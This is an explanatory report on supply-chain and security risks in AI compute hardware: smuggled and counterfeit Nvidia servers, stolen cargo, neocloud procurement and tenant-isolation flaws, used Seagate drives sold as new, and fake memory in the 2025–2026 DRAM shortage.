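An American hyperscaler therefore has no reason to buy from this market. It would pay about five times as much for a server it can order from an approved seller, and it would lose the warranty. The sellers have no reason to approach it either, because a broker holding a smuggled B300 would give up more than $2 million by selling it in Virginia instead of Shenzhen. This price gap does more to keep these machines out of American clusters than any inspection could, and would do so even if the hyperscaler's purchasing department were careless.

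That protection depends on export rules, and it could weaken when they change. In mid-November 2026, the US government restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s then went up for sale, and that a firm called GPU Mart attributed the sales to the rule. If the sellers are data centers that have lost their Chinese tenants, some of these GPUs may go to buyers in other countries at ordinary prices. They would be genuine, though some would be used. A hyperscaler could still get new ones from Nvidia, but a smaller company in a hurry might consider these.

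### Who ends up with the servers

The final buyers in the Supermicro case have not been officially named. Tom's Hardware reported that the intermediary was a company in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. Alibaba denies receiving them. The trade continued after the arrests, and Taiwan has since indicted nine more people over smuggled B300s.

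It is often hard to tell which company in China uses a given server. Many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear American sanctions, according to The Standard. Some rent instead, at up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server. An AI developer that rents this way may be training on diverted hardware it has never seen, and it has to rely on the owner to check where the parts came from.

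The brokers' market seems to attract people with nothing to sell. 财经杂志 followed Zhou Zijie, a speculator who had made money on face-mask fabric during the pandemic and went to Shenzhen in August 2026 to trade B300s. Zhou heard that an owner was staying at a hotel and found 40 or 50 people waiting there, all of them middlemen. One seller took Zhou to a warehouse near the Hong Kong border, where visitors could not bring phones, but then refused to sell one server unless the buyer also signed for eight more to come later. After two months Zhou had not closed a deal. Buyers were unreliable too, and one offered screenshots of large bank transactions that turned out to be false.

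The simplest fraud is probably the most likely. A buyer pays a deposit and no server arrives, which costs the swindler far less than forging a GPU. A warehouse visit without phones offers little protection, since the Supermicro replicas apparently convinced professional auditors.

Middlemen also have a reason to leave no records. An extra broker is useful because he puts more distance between the owner and anyone who might report the sale, but he also makes it harder to learn where the server has been. Anyone who wanted to replace its memory with cheaper modules or alter its management controller's firmware would have had several opportunities, and the buyer would have nobody to ask. None of the smuggling cases described here includes evidence of such tampering, but the way people trade these servers creates the risk.

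Scarcity adds a more ordinary risk, which is that dealers could sell used hardware as new. Resellers in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had sold out and that buyers who needed hardware at once were turning to the H200, the H100 and even the A100, 方 reported. The A100 dates from 2020, so many of those on sale have probably spent years in another data center, and a shortage gives buyers less time to test them.

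Even hardware that the US has licensed for export can reach buyers through irregular channels. The US government allows some H200 sales to China case by case, but the Chinese government has withheld approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong in the fall of 2026. Small quantities got in by indirect routes. An eight-GPU H200 server cost more than $900,000 in China at the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware.

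### Running a server without Nvidia's help

Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems and called unlawful diversion "a recipe for failure". Nvidia has an interest in making these systems sound useless, and people who pay $3 million for one evidently expect it to work. But the lack of support is a real drawback, and it matters more as the machine ages.

If one of the eight GPUs fails, a normal owner reports the serial number, sends back the faulty part and gets a replacement under warranty. The owner of a diverted server can't do this without telling the maker where the machine is, so they have to run with fewer GPUs, buy another server for parts or hire an independent repairer. The repairer has no supply of new GPUs, so the replacement will often come from a broken or used machine. A server that was new and genuine when it crossed the border can therefore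 contain parts of unknown age after its first repair.

Software is a smaller problem. Nvidia's ordinary drivers are easy to download, but some firmware updates come through the server maker's support service. An owner without access to that service may have to leave known security flaws unpatched or get the update from an unofficial source. A recent Nvidia GPU should reject firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, but other components, including the management controller, may check firmware less strictly.

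The same secrecy prevents the owner from checking a serial number against Nvidia's shipping records, because asking would reveal that the owner has diverted hardware. A diverted GPU should still pass attestation, since it is genuine, but attestation provides no information about the brokers who handled it.

### Stolen cargo

Theft is another source of hardware without a documented history, and it is more likely than smuggling to bring suspect parts to Western buyers. Some equipment hijacked in transit has already gone to China, and the best accelerators will probably keep going there because they fetch the highest prices. Memory and drives are easier to sell locally. Thieves paid nothing for the goods, so they can undercut any honest dealer.

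Stolen parts are usually genuine and new, so they pass acceptance testing. In the United States, however, someone who buys stolen goods in good faith generally has to return them to the rightful owner, and the maker can refuse to honor the warranty if it knows the part was stolen. Checking the serial number with the maker before paying would catch many of these parts, provided the victim has reported the theft with a full list of serial numbers.

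A hyperscaler is more likely to lose servers to theft than to buy stolen ones. It would notice a missing truckload immediately, but would have a harder decision if the police recovered the load a week later. The company would want to use the racks, which are worth several million dollars each and might be untouched, but the criminals could have replaced memory modules or drives without damaging anything. Sending the racks back to the factory for inspection would take time, but attestation alone could not rule out such a swap.

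## Clusters rented from neoclouds

An AI company that rents a cluster relies on purchases someone else made. It may never see the machines, and it usually doesn't know which distributor supplied the drives or which parts technicians have replaced. At a large neocloud, the accelerators are probably new and from an approved seller. There is more reason to doubt the hardware of small providers that buy used servers, and machines that earlier customers have controlled.

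### How much the frontier companies rent

On August 25, 2026, Anthropic signed agreements to use Vera Rubin racks that the British neocloud Nscale will install at its Monarch Compute Campus, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, Nscale ordina i chip per Anthropic e cerca fondi*. The agreements are worth up to about $44.6 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to pay the neocloud Lambda about $41.3 billion for Nvidia GPUs through 2034, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). By the fall of 2025, OpenAI had committed up to $22.4 billion to CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, according to a company announcement on Business Wire (2025). CoreWeave has since expanded its relationship with OpenAI, and nine of the top ten AI model providers use its platform, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal*.

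Neoclouds are not the labs' main suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, put Anthropic's total commitments at about $895.4 billion, so the Nscale and Lambda deals make up roughly a tenth. Anthropic has promised more to Google, Broadcom and Amazon.

A contract also doesn't guarantee a running cluster. The analyst Nick Patience reported in November 2026 that Lambda missed a deadline to secure a lease, which allows Anthropic to cancel $34.9 billion of their deal. Sen reported in *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Warns It Needs More 'Financing' Amid $44.6B Anthropic Contract* that Nscale had no binding commitments for the financing it needs. CoreWeave is much further along, with more than 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of September, double its total at the start of the year (CoreWeave, 2026).

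### How a large neocloud buys

CoreWeave's three largest suppliers accounted for 90% of its purchases in 2023, 76% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, according to a company filing quoted in *Primary documents*. *Primary documents* attributes the decline to a broader mix of server makers, including Dell and Supermicro. Nvidia remained the only source of the GPUs, and some of CoreWeave's customers specify Nvidia GPUs in their contracts.

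Such figures are only weak evidence of where the equipment comes from. They suggest that CoreWeave buys most of its equipment from a few companies in very large orders, which a broker would have trouble filling. But they leave out the sellers of the other 40%, which could include anything from transformers to spare drives. With more server makers, more purchasing departments also choose the memory and power supplies inside the servers.

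Lambda buys from an OEM, Supermicro. It has installed several of Supermicro's eight-GPU servers at a data center in Columbus, Ohio, along with complete GB200 and GB300 racks, according to an announcement by Supermicro (2025). Nscale has used Dell's version of the GB300 rack. For the Anthropic project, Nscale has ordered GPUs, network equipment and other hardware, and it can no longer cancel or postpone some of those orders on its own.

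Nvidia is often closely involved even when an OEM makes the sale. For example, according to The Next Web (2026), Nvidia has invested in Lambda, supplies the chips for Lambda's planned site in Texas, and has a separate arrangement with the site's developer to secure the capacity. Someone would probably notice quickly if an Nvidia GPU never arrived at such a site.

New GPUs do not pass through the open market if the neocloud gets them directly from Nvidia or in servers from Dell or Supermicro. The cheaper parts around them still may, as they may in a hyperscaler's racks, and so may any spares the neocloud buys later.

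### How a small neocloud buys

A provider that wants 50 servers has less influence with Nvidia and may have to wait behind much larger orders. It can buy through the authorized channel, from an OEM or an approved reseller, or from an independent seller with hardware available now.

Edgevana's *GPU Hardware For Purchase* (2026), a listing dated May 26, shows what such a provider could buy. It advertised 158,272 GPUs, including some older hardware, but about 91% were in two lots of new GB300 racks with delivery planned for that summer.

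| Lot | GPUs | Condition | Delivery and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 servers | 368 | Pre-owned | In a warehouse and ready to ship; location disclosed only under a confidentiality agreement |
| H100 servers in Europe | 3,200 | Pre-owned | Two weeks from the purchase order; full parts list under the same kind of agreement |
| Liquid-cooled H100 servers | 2,000 | Recertified by the manufacturer | Six to eight weeks; one-year manufacturer's warranty |
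| Supermicro H100 servers | 2,640 | 100 refurbished servers and 230 new ones | Two to six weeks; one-year warranty on the refurbished servers, full Supermicro warranty on the new ones |

Selling used servers as used is legitimate, and nothing in the listing suggests that any of these parts were fake. But used servers from an independent seller pass through the open market, and the buyer needs records from every previous owner to know their history. A manufacturer's recertification makes up for some missing records, since the manufacturer has presumably inspected the machine and has to honor the warranty. Whether the new racks also pass through the open market depends on whether their manufacturers have approved the seller.

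All 330 servers in the mixed lot contain the same model of GPU, so a later owner could advertise the 100 refurbished ones as new. That would make them counterfeits, even though the original sale was honest. A list of the refurbished servers' serial numbers would prevent this, provided it stays with the machines.

Edgevana asks for a 25% deposit, 50% at a midpoint and the last 25% on delivery, so a buyer has paid three-quarters of the price before it can test anything. Staged payment is common for expensive equipment, but it leaves a small company with little to withhold if the servers turn out to be in poor condition. Anthropic's deal with Nscale is much safer for the customer, because Anthropic pays only as it accepts the capacity Nscale delivers.

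Neoclouds have more reason to buy used GPUs because they can now rent out older chips for more. CoreWeave said rents for Ampere and Hopper chips, which include the A100, H100 and H200, had risen 30% to 50% in one quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). The supply of used GPUs might grow too, because neoclouds carry a lot of debt and the creditors of one that fails would want to sell its servers quickly. By then, the employees who kept the repair records might have left.

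No public record shows which neoclouds bought Edgevana's servers, or whether a frontier lab has trained on used servers. Labs seem unlikely to use them for their largest training runs, because they want the newest chips in one large, uniform cluster. A lab might rent older machines for smaller experiments or to answer customers' requests.

### Nvidia's rules for its partners

According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has introduced a whitelist that cut the number of companies that can buy its chips in Asia by more than half. Nvidia has also reportedly told its cloud partners worldwide that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies, though existing leases can continue. The instruction was reportedly verbal, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

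The whitelist is meant to keep chips away from China, so it is only indirect evidence of where a cluster's hardware came from. A neocloud on the list can buy new GPUs through the authorized channel, which gives it less reason to use a broker. But it can still buy used GPUs, and its place on the list is no evidence about its drives. Companies that Nvidia removes may have to rely on resellers, so the whitelist could push some weaker buyers toward the open market. The 51% rule concerns who rents the machines, so complying with it is not evidence of where they came from.

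Nvidia also requires Southeast Asian providers that want to become its cloud partners to use Fleet Intelligence, software that reports on the GPUs in a data center. Unlike a whitelist, this provides evidence about particular chips. If a GPU that should be in Malaysia stops reporting, Nvidia has a reason to investigate. The software can't prove that a GPU was new when it arrived or show who supplied the power supplies or memory. If Nvidia or the provider shared several years of its records, a later buyer could see how heavily the provider had used each GPU.

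### What SemiAnalysis found when it rented clusters

The best recent evidence about neoclouds' security comes from *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), which describes tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis ran on 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026. The testers used a customer's account to check for outdated software with known flaws, run performance tests and simulate hardware failures. They also interviewed customers and providers about parts of the system that a customer can't see. The weaknesses they exploited were already public, and some were more than three years old.

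At some providers, the testers could see information about other customers because the network connecting the servers' management controllers was left open. In other cases, the provider had not properly separated customers on InfiniBand, the fast network that links GPU servers. One mistake of this kind exposed 532 machine names and network endpoints. On another cluster, the testers' four servers could not contact one another, yet the testers could find 80 machines on the shared network.

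Another provider gave its customers a monitoring dashboard with an access key that could read the logs of every other customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. At the worst provider, several customers shared old control software. The testers built an attack in an afternoon that could run code in another customer's account, and they tried it on a second account of their own.

Every provider either confirmed a repair or let SemiAnalysis verify one within 90 days. Nanos and colleagues describe individual cases and don't give a failure rate for the 25 providers, so their title is stronger than their evidence. The providers also knew who was testing them, so some may have offered their best machines, though one blamed a missing security key on its rush to hand over a cluster. Such faults also occur outside neoclouds. An environment at Microsoft's Azure was running an outdated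 Nvidia driver.

None of the faults that Nanos and colleagues describe involved counterfeit hardware. This is reassuring about the GPUs, because the performance tests, which take a few hours in full, would probably have exposed a chip much slower than the model on its label. It is weaker evidence about the other components, because the testers were not looking for used drives or fake capacitors, and both could have performed normally.

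For a company worried about theft of its model weights, the faults SemiAnalysis found are more urgent than counterfeits. An attacker can exploit an open management network from a rented account, using published instructions. To steal weights through a counterfeit part, an attacker would have to alter the part, get it into the right cluster and find a way to send the data out.

### Machines with previous tenants

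One of the findings concerns the hardware's history. Many providers rent out bare-metal machines, which are whole physical servers with no other customer's software on them. The customer usually has root access, meaning full control of the operating system. Nvidia's BlueField data processing units are network cards with their own processors. In their default setting, someone with root access to the server can also get into the card and replace its software.

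The provider normally erases the server's disk when a customer leaves, but the card keeps its software in its own storage, so anything a previous customer put there would survive. SemiAnalysis checked only a handful of providers for the connection that lets a customer write to the card, and found it open on at least one host. It did not report that anyone had used the connection to leave altered software behind.

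A neocloud could buy a genuine card directly from Nvidia and still give its second customer a device with an unknown history. To prevent this, the provider has to block the server from accessing the card, then reinstall the card's software and firmware whenever a customer leaves.

This matters more when a lab needs capacity at short notice than when it is the first tenant of a new campus, because short-notice capacity is more likely to consist of machines already in use. Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The share of that hardware that had earlier tenants is not known.

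Frontier labs already reduce their exposure to shared systems. Nanos and colleagues report that the labs rent bare-metal clusters, treat the provider's network as untrusted and generally give its staff read-only access to system information. These arrangements keep other customers out of the lab's machines, but the neocloud's staff still have to replace broken parts, such as power supplies.

### What a tenant can check

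Root access lets a tenant learn a good deal about a bare-metal server without opening it.

| Part | What the tenant can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Serial number, firmware, attestation and recorded memory faults | Earlier owners and hours of use |
| Drive | Model, serial number and the drive's own log of hours in use | Whether someone has reset the log |
| Memory module | Maker and part number stored on the module | Whether the stored information is true |
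| Data processing unit | Firmware version, and whether the server can get into the card | Changes by an earlier tenant |
| Power supply | Often nothing | Age, maker and source of its components |

Much of this information comes from the part itself, so a forger who can alter the part can falsify the information. Heavy-load test results are harder to fake, but they show only how well the hardware works during the test.

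Good security can make it harder for a tenant to check the hardware. A tenant could learn more about the power supplies and fans from the server's management controller, but the provider should keep tenants away from that controller because it can take over the machine. The same is true of the data processing unit. A tenant on a well-run cluster therefore has to trust the provider's account of some of the most sensitive parts. Where one lab rents the entire cluster, the provider could regularly send the lab a copy of the controllers' inventory without giving it control of them.

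Repairs create another gap. A tenant that records every serial number on the first day and repeats the inventory each night will notice when a technician replaces a GPU, drive or memory module, but it won't learn where the replacement came from. Technicians can often change a power supply while the server keeps running, and the tenant's operating system may show no trace of the change.

### What a contract can add

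RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), the best-known security framework for model weights, covers hardware suppliers in broad terms. It describes 38 ways to attack the weights, including through an AI company's equipment, and defines five levels of protection against increasingly capable attackers. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to these levels. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed hardware procurement among the measures for ensuring that only trusted code and hardware run.

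These policies set goals but don't specify which distributors a neocloud may use. Any detailed rules would have to be in the labs' contracts with their providers, which are mostly confidential. Such rules could resemble the US defense clause on counterfeit parts, which requires contractors to keep records that make parts traceable and to impose the same duties on their subcontractors.

A lab could start by naming approved sellers for each kind of part. The list should cover the neocloud's original order, spare parts, and the server maker's purchases. It should also say what happens when no approved seller has stock. Otherwise, buyers are likely to turn to brokers during a shortage.

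The neocloud could then provide a parts record with the serial number, seller and purchase date of every replaceable component. The lab would compare this record with its own inventory before accepting the cluster. A mismatch might be a clerical error, but the lab would know which machines to open. The record should also list when previous tenants used the cluster and when the neocloud last reinstalled each card's firmware.

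If the provider wants to use a different model or seller, it should have to notify the lab before installing the part. Replacing a failed drive can't always wait for legal approval, so the contract could allow emergency repairs with spares that the lab has already checked.

Audit rights make these promises easier to enforce. The replicas in the Supermicro case showed that a planned warehouse visit can establish very little, so the lab's inspectors should choose for themselves which machines to examine, check the spare-parts shelf and trace some of the parts back to invoices. They would not have to open every server, because even a small random sample would make widespread substitution risky for the provider.

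All this is easier for a lab that spends billions of dollars than for a startup renting eight GPUs. But a large contract can also encourage bad purchases. Nscale faces penalties for late delivery, and Anthropic may be able to drop a late part of the project without owing anything more for it. According to Trading Center, an industry-wide shortage of GPU systems can excuse some delays, but only if Nscale placed binding orders in time. The manager of a project waiting for a few thousand power supplies might still be tempted to buy them from a broker. A contract that also excused delays caused by rejecting parts from unapproved sellers would remove much of that temptation.

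## Used Seagate data-center drives sold as new

In early 2025, buyers in Germany and several other countries discovered that Seagate hard drives sold to them as new had already run for years. Some had bought them from dealers on Seagate's list. Nobody has publicly reported such a drive in a frontier AI cluster. The largest cloud companies are unlikely to receive one because of how they buy drives, but smaller operators are more exposed.

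### From the first reports to a raid in Malaysia

In January 2025, a reader of the German technology site heise online bought two 14-terabyte drives from Seagate's Exos server line. The casings had minor damage. The drives passed their self-tests, but a second diagnostic log showed that they had run for 10,000 and 15,000 hours. The reader ordered replacements from another dealer, and those had run for 22,000 hours, according to heise online's *Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods*. When the site's journalists ordered two drives undercover, the dealer canceled the order and said its quality control had just found that the goods were used.

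About 50 readers soon reported similar drives, according to heise online's *Fraud with Seagate hard disks*, and the number passed 200 in early February. Most of the drives had between 15,000 and 50,000 hours of use, and the average was about 25,000, or nearly three years of continuous running. Because these readers chose to check their drives and write in, their reports can't be used to estimate what share of all Seagate drives on sale were used. Kreß (2025) warned colleagues in *Vorsicht bei Seagate Server-Festplatten* that all 16 drives a physics institute of RWTH Aachen University had bought from a local dealer the previous fall had about three years of use.

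The drives' origin is less certain. heise online's *Hard disk fraud* suggested that many came from Chinese farms for Chia, a cryptocurrency whose users earn coins by setting aside storage space. The network had shrunk from about 34 exabytes in the summer of 2024 to about 19. The lost 15 exabytes would fill roughly a million 16-terabyte drives, and about 400,000 of those would be Seagate's, based on its market share of a little over 40%. This rough calculation assumes that all the drives were the same size and that Chia farmers bought each brand in proportion to its sales. It also counts all the drives that left the network, and nobody knows how many of them dealers later sold as new. CyberInsider attributed the figure of a million drives to Seagate, which makes it look like the manufacturer's own count.

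Seagate gave a different explanation. According to heise online, the company told the British site Blocks & Files that most of the drives came from server makers or a cloud provider, which had legally sold them on the used market before someone else passed them off as new. Each account could be true of some of the drives.

In May 2025, Malaysian officials and Seagate's security staff raided a storage room outside Kuala Lumpur and seized almost 700 Seagate drives. They also found drives from Western Digital and Toshiba. According to heise online's *"End-to-end fraud" with hard drives*, six men there were resetting the drives' logs, cleaning the casings and attaching new labels, some of which passed off desktop drives as more expensive models for surveillance systems. A sales manager had noticed suspiciously low prices on the shopping sites Shopee and Lazada. The workshop took in thousands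 of dollars a month and sold to buyers in Southeast Asia, so it was probably not the main source of the drives in Germany.

### What the two logs show

Hard drives from every maker keep a health log called SMART, which records hours of operation, faulty sectors and other signs of wear. The sellers reset this log. Seagate's server drives also keep records called FARM, short for Field Accessible Reliability Metrics, which the sellers did not reset at first. Anyone with administrator access can read both with a free program, smartmontools.

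A commenter on Tom's Hardware's *Fraudulent hard drive scandal deepens at Seagate* posted the SMART and FARM readings for a drive bought in December 2024, reportedly from an official German reseller. SMART showed 1,677 hours of use, or about 70 days, which is roughly how long the buyer had owned the drive. FARM showed 25,958 hours. The difference of 24,281 hours means the drive had run for about two years and nine months before the sale. A second drive from the same buyer had a difference of 24,378 hours, so the two had probably been used in the same machine or building.

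The first drive's FARM log also listed only 1,347 hours for the spindle, the motor that turns the disks, although the drive had supposedly been on for almost 26,000. The reset may have wiped some of the data behind the log. Seagate later explained that FARM draws on several internal logs and that clearing one of them affects the result.

Sellers eventually learned to change FARM's total hours as well, starting with 20-terabyte Exos drives, according to heise online's *Even more sophisticated*. The log also records hours for each read/write head, and these still showed that those drives were used. Other sellers replaced the drives' serial numbers with real ones from newer drives that had years of warranty left, according to heise online's *Ironwolf also affected*.

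| Check | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| SMART log | Hours of use and recorded faults | The seller resets the log |
| Total hours in FARM | Use hidden by a SMART reset | The seller changes the total; other makers' drives have no FARM log |
| Hours per head in FARM | Use hidden by a changed total | The seller may learn to change these too |
| Warranty lookup | An earlier sale, or a drive first sold inside a server | The seller copies a newer drive's serial number |
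| Heavy-load test | A drive that is slow or about to fail | A healthy used drive passes |

The table's last row matters most for a data center, because acceptance testing relies on heavy-load tests. A buyer who also wants to know a drive's age has to read its logs on arrival and look for duplicate serial numbers. A large operator can automate this for every drive. Checking age is harder with Western Digital and Toshiba drives, which keep no comparable record that survives a reset. Seagate is therefore prominent in this case partly because its logs are better.

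A serial number is also much weaker proof of identity than the signed report a GPU can produce. Some newer data-center solid-state drives, which store data on chips instead of spinning disks, support the same kind of attestation. Attestation would expose a copied serial number if the maker's certificate included the real one but, as with GPUs, it wouldn't reveal earlier use.

### How approved dealers came to sell used drives

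Readers named about a dozen dealers, and five of them were on Seagate's list of certified partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate responds to fraudulent hard drives scandal*. Certification clearly didn't guarantee where each drive came from. These numbers don't show that certified dealers were nearly as risky as the rest, though, since they may have sold far more drives.

Alternate, one of the retailers, said it had bought the drives as new from established German suppliers, which hadn't known they were used either (heise online). At the time, Seagate could advise dealers to buy from its authorized distributors but could not forbid them to buy elsewhere. A dealer could deal honestly with Seagate and still fill a gap in its stock with drives from the open market.

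Seagate has since changed its partner contracts to require official partners to buy its drives only from authorized distributors. If partners comply, that closes the most obvious gap. The retailer Proshop later sold ten more used drives that had come from a German distributor without Seagate's approval. Proshop told heise online that it now bought only from official distributors, but that these ten had apparently come in through its automated purchasing system.

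Buying from an approved dealer is still safer than buying from an unknown one. An approved dealer can lose its contract and is easy to find, and most of the retailers in this case took the drives back.

### How AI companies buy drives

Solid-state drives usually feed data to the GPUs, while hard drives hold larger collections that software reads less often, such as raw training data and old copies of a model. Only three companies still make hard drives, so a hyperscaler can easily buy from them directly.

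Data centers accounted for 195 of the 218 exabytes that Seagate shipped in the quarter ending in early July 2026, according to Seagate's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Cloud companies bought most of that. Seagate had already promised the vast majority of its high-capacity drives to customers into 2028, and it takes their orders before it starts making the drives. The contracts cover all of 2027 and specify the model and price. According to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, by October some agreements with cloud companies ran into 2030, and customers had booked anything Seagate could make beyond its planned output.

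A used drive would be unlikely to end up in such an order, because the hyperscaler knows which models it will receive and has no reason to buy through a dealer. Used drives are more likely to get in through small purchases outside the contract, such as replacements for discontinued models.

Less is known about smaller operators. Many get their drives inside servers from companies such as Dell, and Seagate reported that its sales to server makers were growing quickly. Seagate was also talking more often with neoclouds and leading model developers, so some of them may soon have their own supply contracts. Others buy from distributors and dealers. According to heise online, the companies that readers named in 2025 included Bechtle and Wortmann, which equip businesses as well as home users.

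These smaller buyers have had the most trouble getting drives in 2026. In 2025, the market research firm TrendForce found that waits for high-capacity hard drives had grown from a few weeks to more than a year, according to StorageNewsletter. Tom's Hardware's *AI triggers hard drive shortage amidst DRAM squeeze* later cited a report of two-year waits. By August 2026, customers who wanted drives for 2028 or 2029 could find all the available slots taken, according to TechRadar's *Could Seagate follow Micron*. Seagate's price per terabyte rose 10% in the year to the June quarter, and its forecast implied a rise of almost 20% for the following quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *STX Stock Rallies As Much As 9% After-Hours On Q4 Beat*.

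The shortage gives a company with no contract a good reason to buy from a broker, but there is no public evidence that cluster operators have done so in large numbers. They can instead delay an expansion, rent cloud storage or delete old data. The shortage also makes it easier to sell used drives as used, so fraud hasn't necessarily grown along with prices.

Some cloud companies have switched to solid-state drives, which are also faked. SlashGear's *Why You Should Think Twice* reports that a Japanese publication tested a convincing copy of Samsung's 990 Pro, a consumer model, and heise online's *Before Black Friday* warned about used solid-state drives sold as new on Amazon's marketplace. Neither case involved data-center models. A used solid-state drive could be a worse purchase than a used hard drive, because writing data wears out its memory cells. After two years of constant writes, a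 drive may have little life left, and a reset log would hide the wear.

### How much redundancy helps

Large storage systems are designed to tolerate drive failures. A typical design splits a file into pieces, calculates some extra pieces from them and puts each on a different drive. With eight original pieces and three extra ones, the system can rebuild the file from any eight of the 11. It loses data only if four of the 11 drives fail before it has rebuilt the contents of any of them.

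A rough calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose a rebuild takes a week and a new drive has a 0.03% chance of failing in any week, or about 1.5% a year. There are 330 ways to choose four drives from 11, so the chance that four fail in the same week is about 330 × 0.0003⁴, or 3 in a trillion. A system with 1,000 such groups would have about a 1 in 7 million chance of losing data in a year. If every drive were worn out and ten times as likely to fail, the chance would be 10,000 times higher, but still only about 1 in 700.

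Redundancy can therefore tolerate many bad drives if they fail independently, but used drives from one source may not. They may have the same firmware and the same years of heat and vibration, and rebuilding one failed drive puts extra work on the others. If all 11 drives fail on the same day, the three extra pieces cannot recover the data. In 2019, Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned that a firmware bug would permanently disable some of its solid-state drives after 32,768 hours of use, and that drives installed together could fail almost simultaneously.

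The 16 drives in Aachen could have filled such a group alone. An operator that spreads each delivery across many groups, and mixes drives of different ages and makes, would face far less risk from such a batch. It would still have to spend money and labor on worn drives, and a small cluster with a single storage box can't spread them out. A separate backup on other hardware is better protection for data that can't be replaced.

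### Leftover data and altered firmware

Resetting a drive's health log doesn't erase the files on it. One buyer of two "new" Exos drives with about 18,000 hidden hours of use found that they still carried markings from an earlier multi-drive storage system, according to a comment in the Hacker News thread *Seagate: 'new' hard drives used for tens of thousands of hours*. The evidence is stronger for cheap external drives. In 2025, the Austrian data-recovery company Attingo bought some that contained old disks, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Pozor na levné SSD z internetu*. A previous user's data, including video from television recording systems, still filled 40% to 80% of the storage space.

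Old files do little harm to a buyer who erases the drive before using it. An AI company should worry more about its own retired drives, which might contain training data or model weights. If Seagate is right that some of the drives in this case came from a cloud provider, equipment from large data centers does end up with strangers. Nobody has reported finding an AI company's data this way. The simplest precaution is to encrypt everything on a drive from the start, because the owner can then destroy the key instead of trusting a recycler to erase the drive.

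The drives in the Seagate case had false logs and labels, but there are no reports that anyone had added code to their firmware to steal or change data. Counterfeit consumer drives often have altered firmware, usually to exaggerate their capacity. TechSpot's *Redditor's latest fake-drive purchase reveals a 60GB microSD card* (2026) describes a "16TB SSD" that was a memory card with weights inside the case. Once such a device reaches its real capacity, new files overwrite old ones. Filling the drive with test data and reading it back reveals the false capacity.

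Spies have gone further, with malware that the security company Kaspersky described in 2015. It could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from several major makers, including Seagate, and survive reformatting. The attackers had installed it on chosen targets' computers, and it had nothing to do with the trade in used drives. Many newer drives accept only firmware signed by their maker, which makes such an attack harder. Hostile firmware in an Exos hard drive also couldn't read the server's memory directly, because a separate controller moves data between the drive and memory. Data-center solid-state drives usually have direct access to memory, so an operator that has to buy one from a broker has more reason to reinstall its firmware before using it.

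## Fake memory modules in the shortage of 2025 and 2026

Contract prices for ordinary memory have more than tripled since the fall of 2025, and forgers have responded with modules that contain plastic or outdated chips. The known fakes are for laptops and desktop PCs, and most would fail as soon as someone switched on the computer. Used or low-grade genuine chips are a bigger risk to an AI cluster because they can pass the same tests as new ones.

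### How AI demand caused the shortage

DRAM is the working memory of phones, PCs and servers. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron earned about 90% of global DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). All three also make high-bandwidth memory for accelerators, which competes with ordinary DRAM for factory space. In January 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026) reported that suppliers were moving their most advanced production to high-bandwidth and server memory, which left less for other buyers. SK hynix had already sold all its chips for 2026, and new factories for conventional memory won't open until 2027 or 2028, according to Cyprus Mail's *The AI frenzy is driving a memory chip supply crisis* (2025).

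AI companies also need more ordinary memory. AI agents do much of their work on general-purpose servers, which use plug-in modules called RDIMMs. An RDIMM has an extra chip that relays the processor's signals, so one server can hold more memory. 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* reports that TrendForce expected supply to still fall short of server demand in the fourth quarter of 2026, even though memory makers had shifted production toward smaller RDIMMs.

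TrendForce found that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025. It put the rise at 93–98% for the first quarter of 2026 and forecast 13–18% for the third, according to CNA's *Smaller phone and laptop makers dig in for years of memory scarcity*. For the fourth quarter, it forecast 10–15%. Even without the second quarter, the low ends of these ranges would bring prices to about 3.5 times their original level. TrendForce expects smaller rises in 2027, falling to 0–5% in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At retail in the United States, a 32-gigabyte kit of DDR5, the current generation of PC and server memory, cost about $675 in late November, according to Pritchard's *RAM Prices in 2027* (2026).

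Buyers can't always get memory even when they can pay for it. The component distributor Sourceability reported delivery times of 30 to 52 weeks for the first quarter of 2026, according to the Finnish magazine ETN. Several makers were selling only on allocation, deciding how much each customer could buy, and hyperscalers and other AI companies got priority. The wait may have changed since then, but in July SK hynix's chief executive predicted that 2027 would be the industry's worst year ever for supply.

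### The fakes that buyers found

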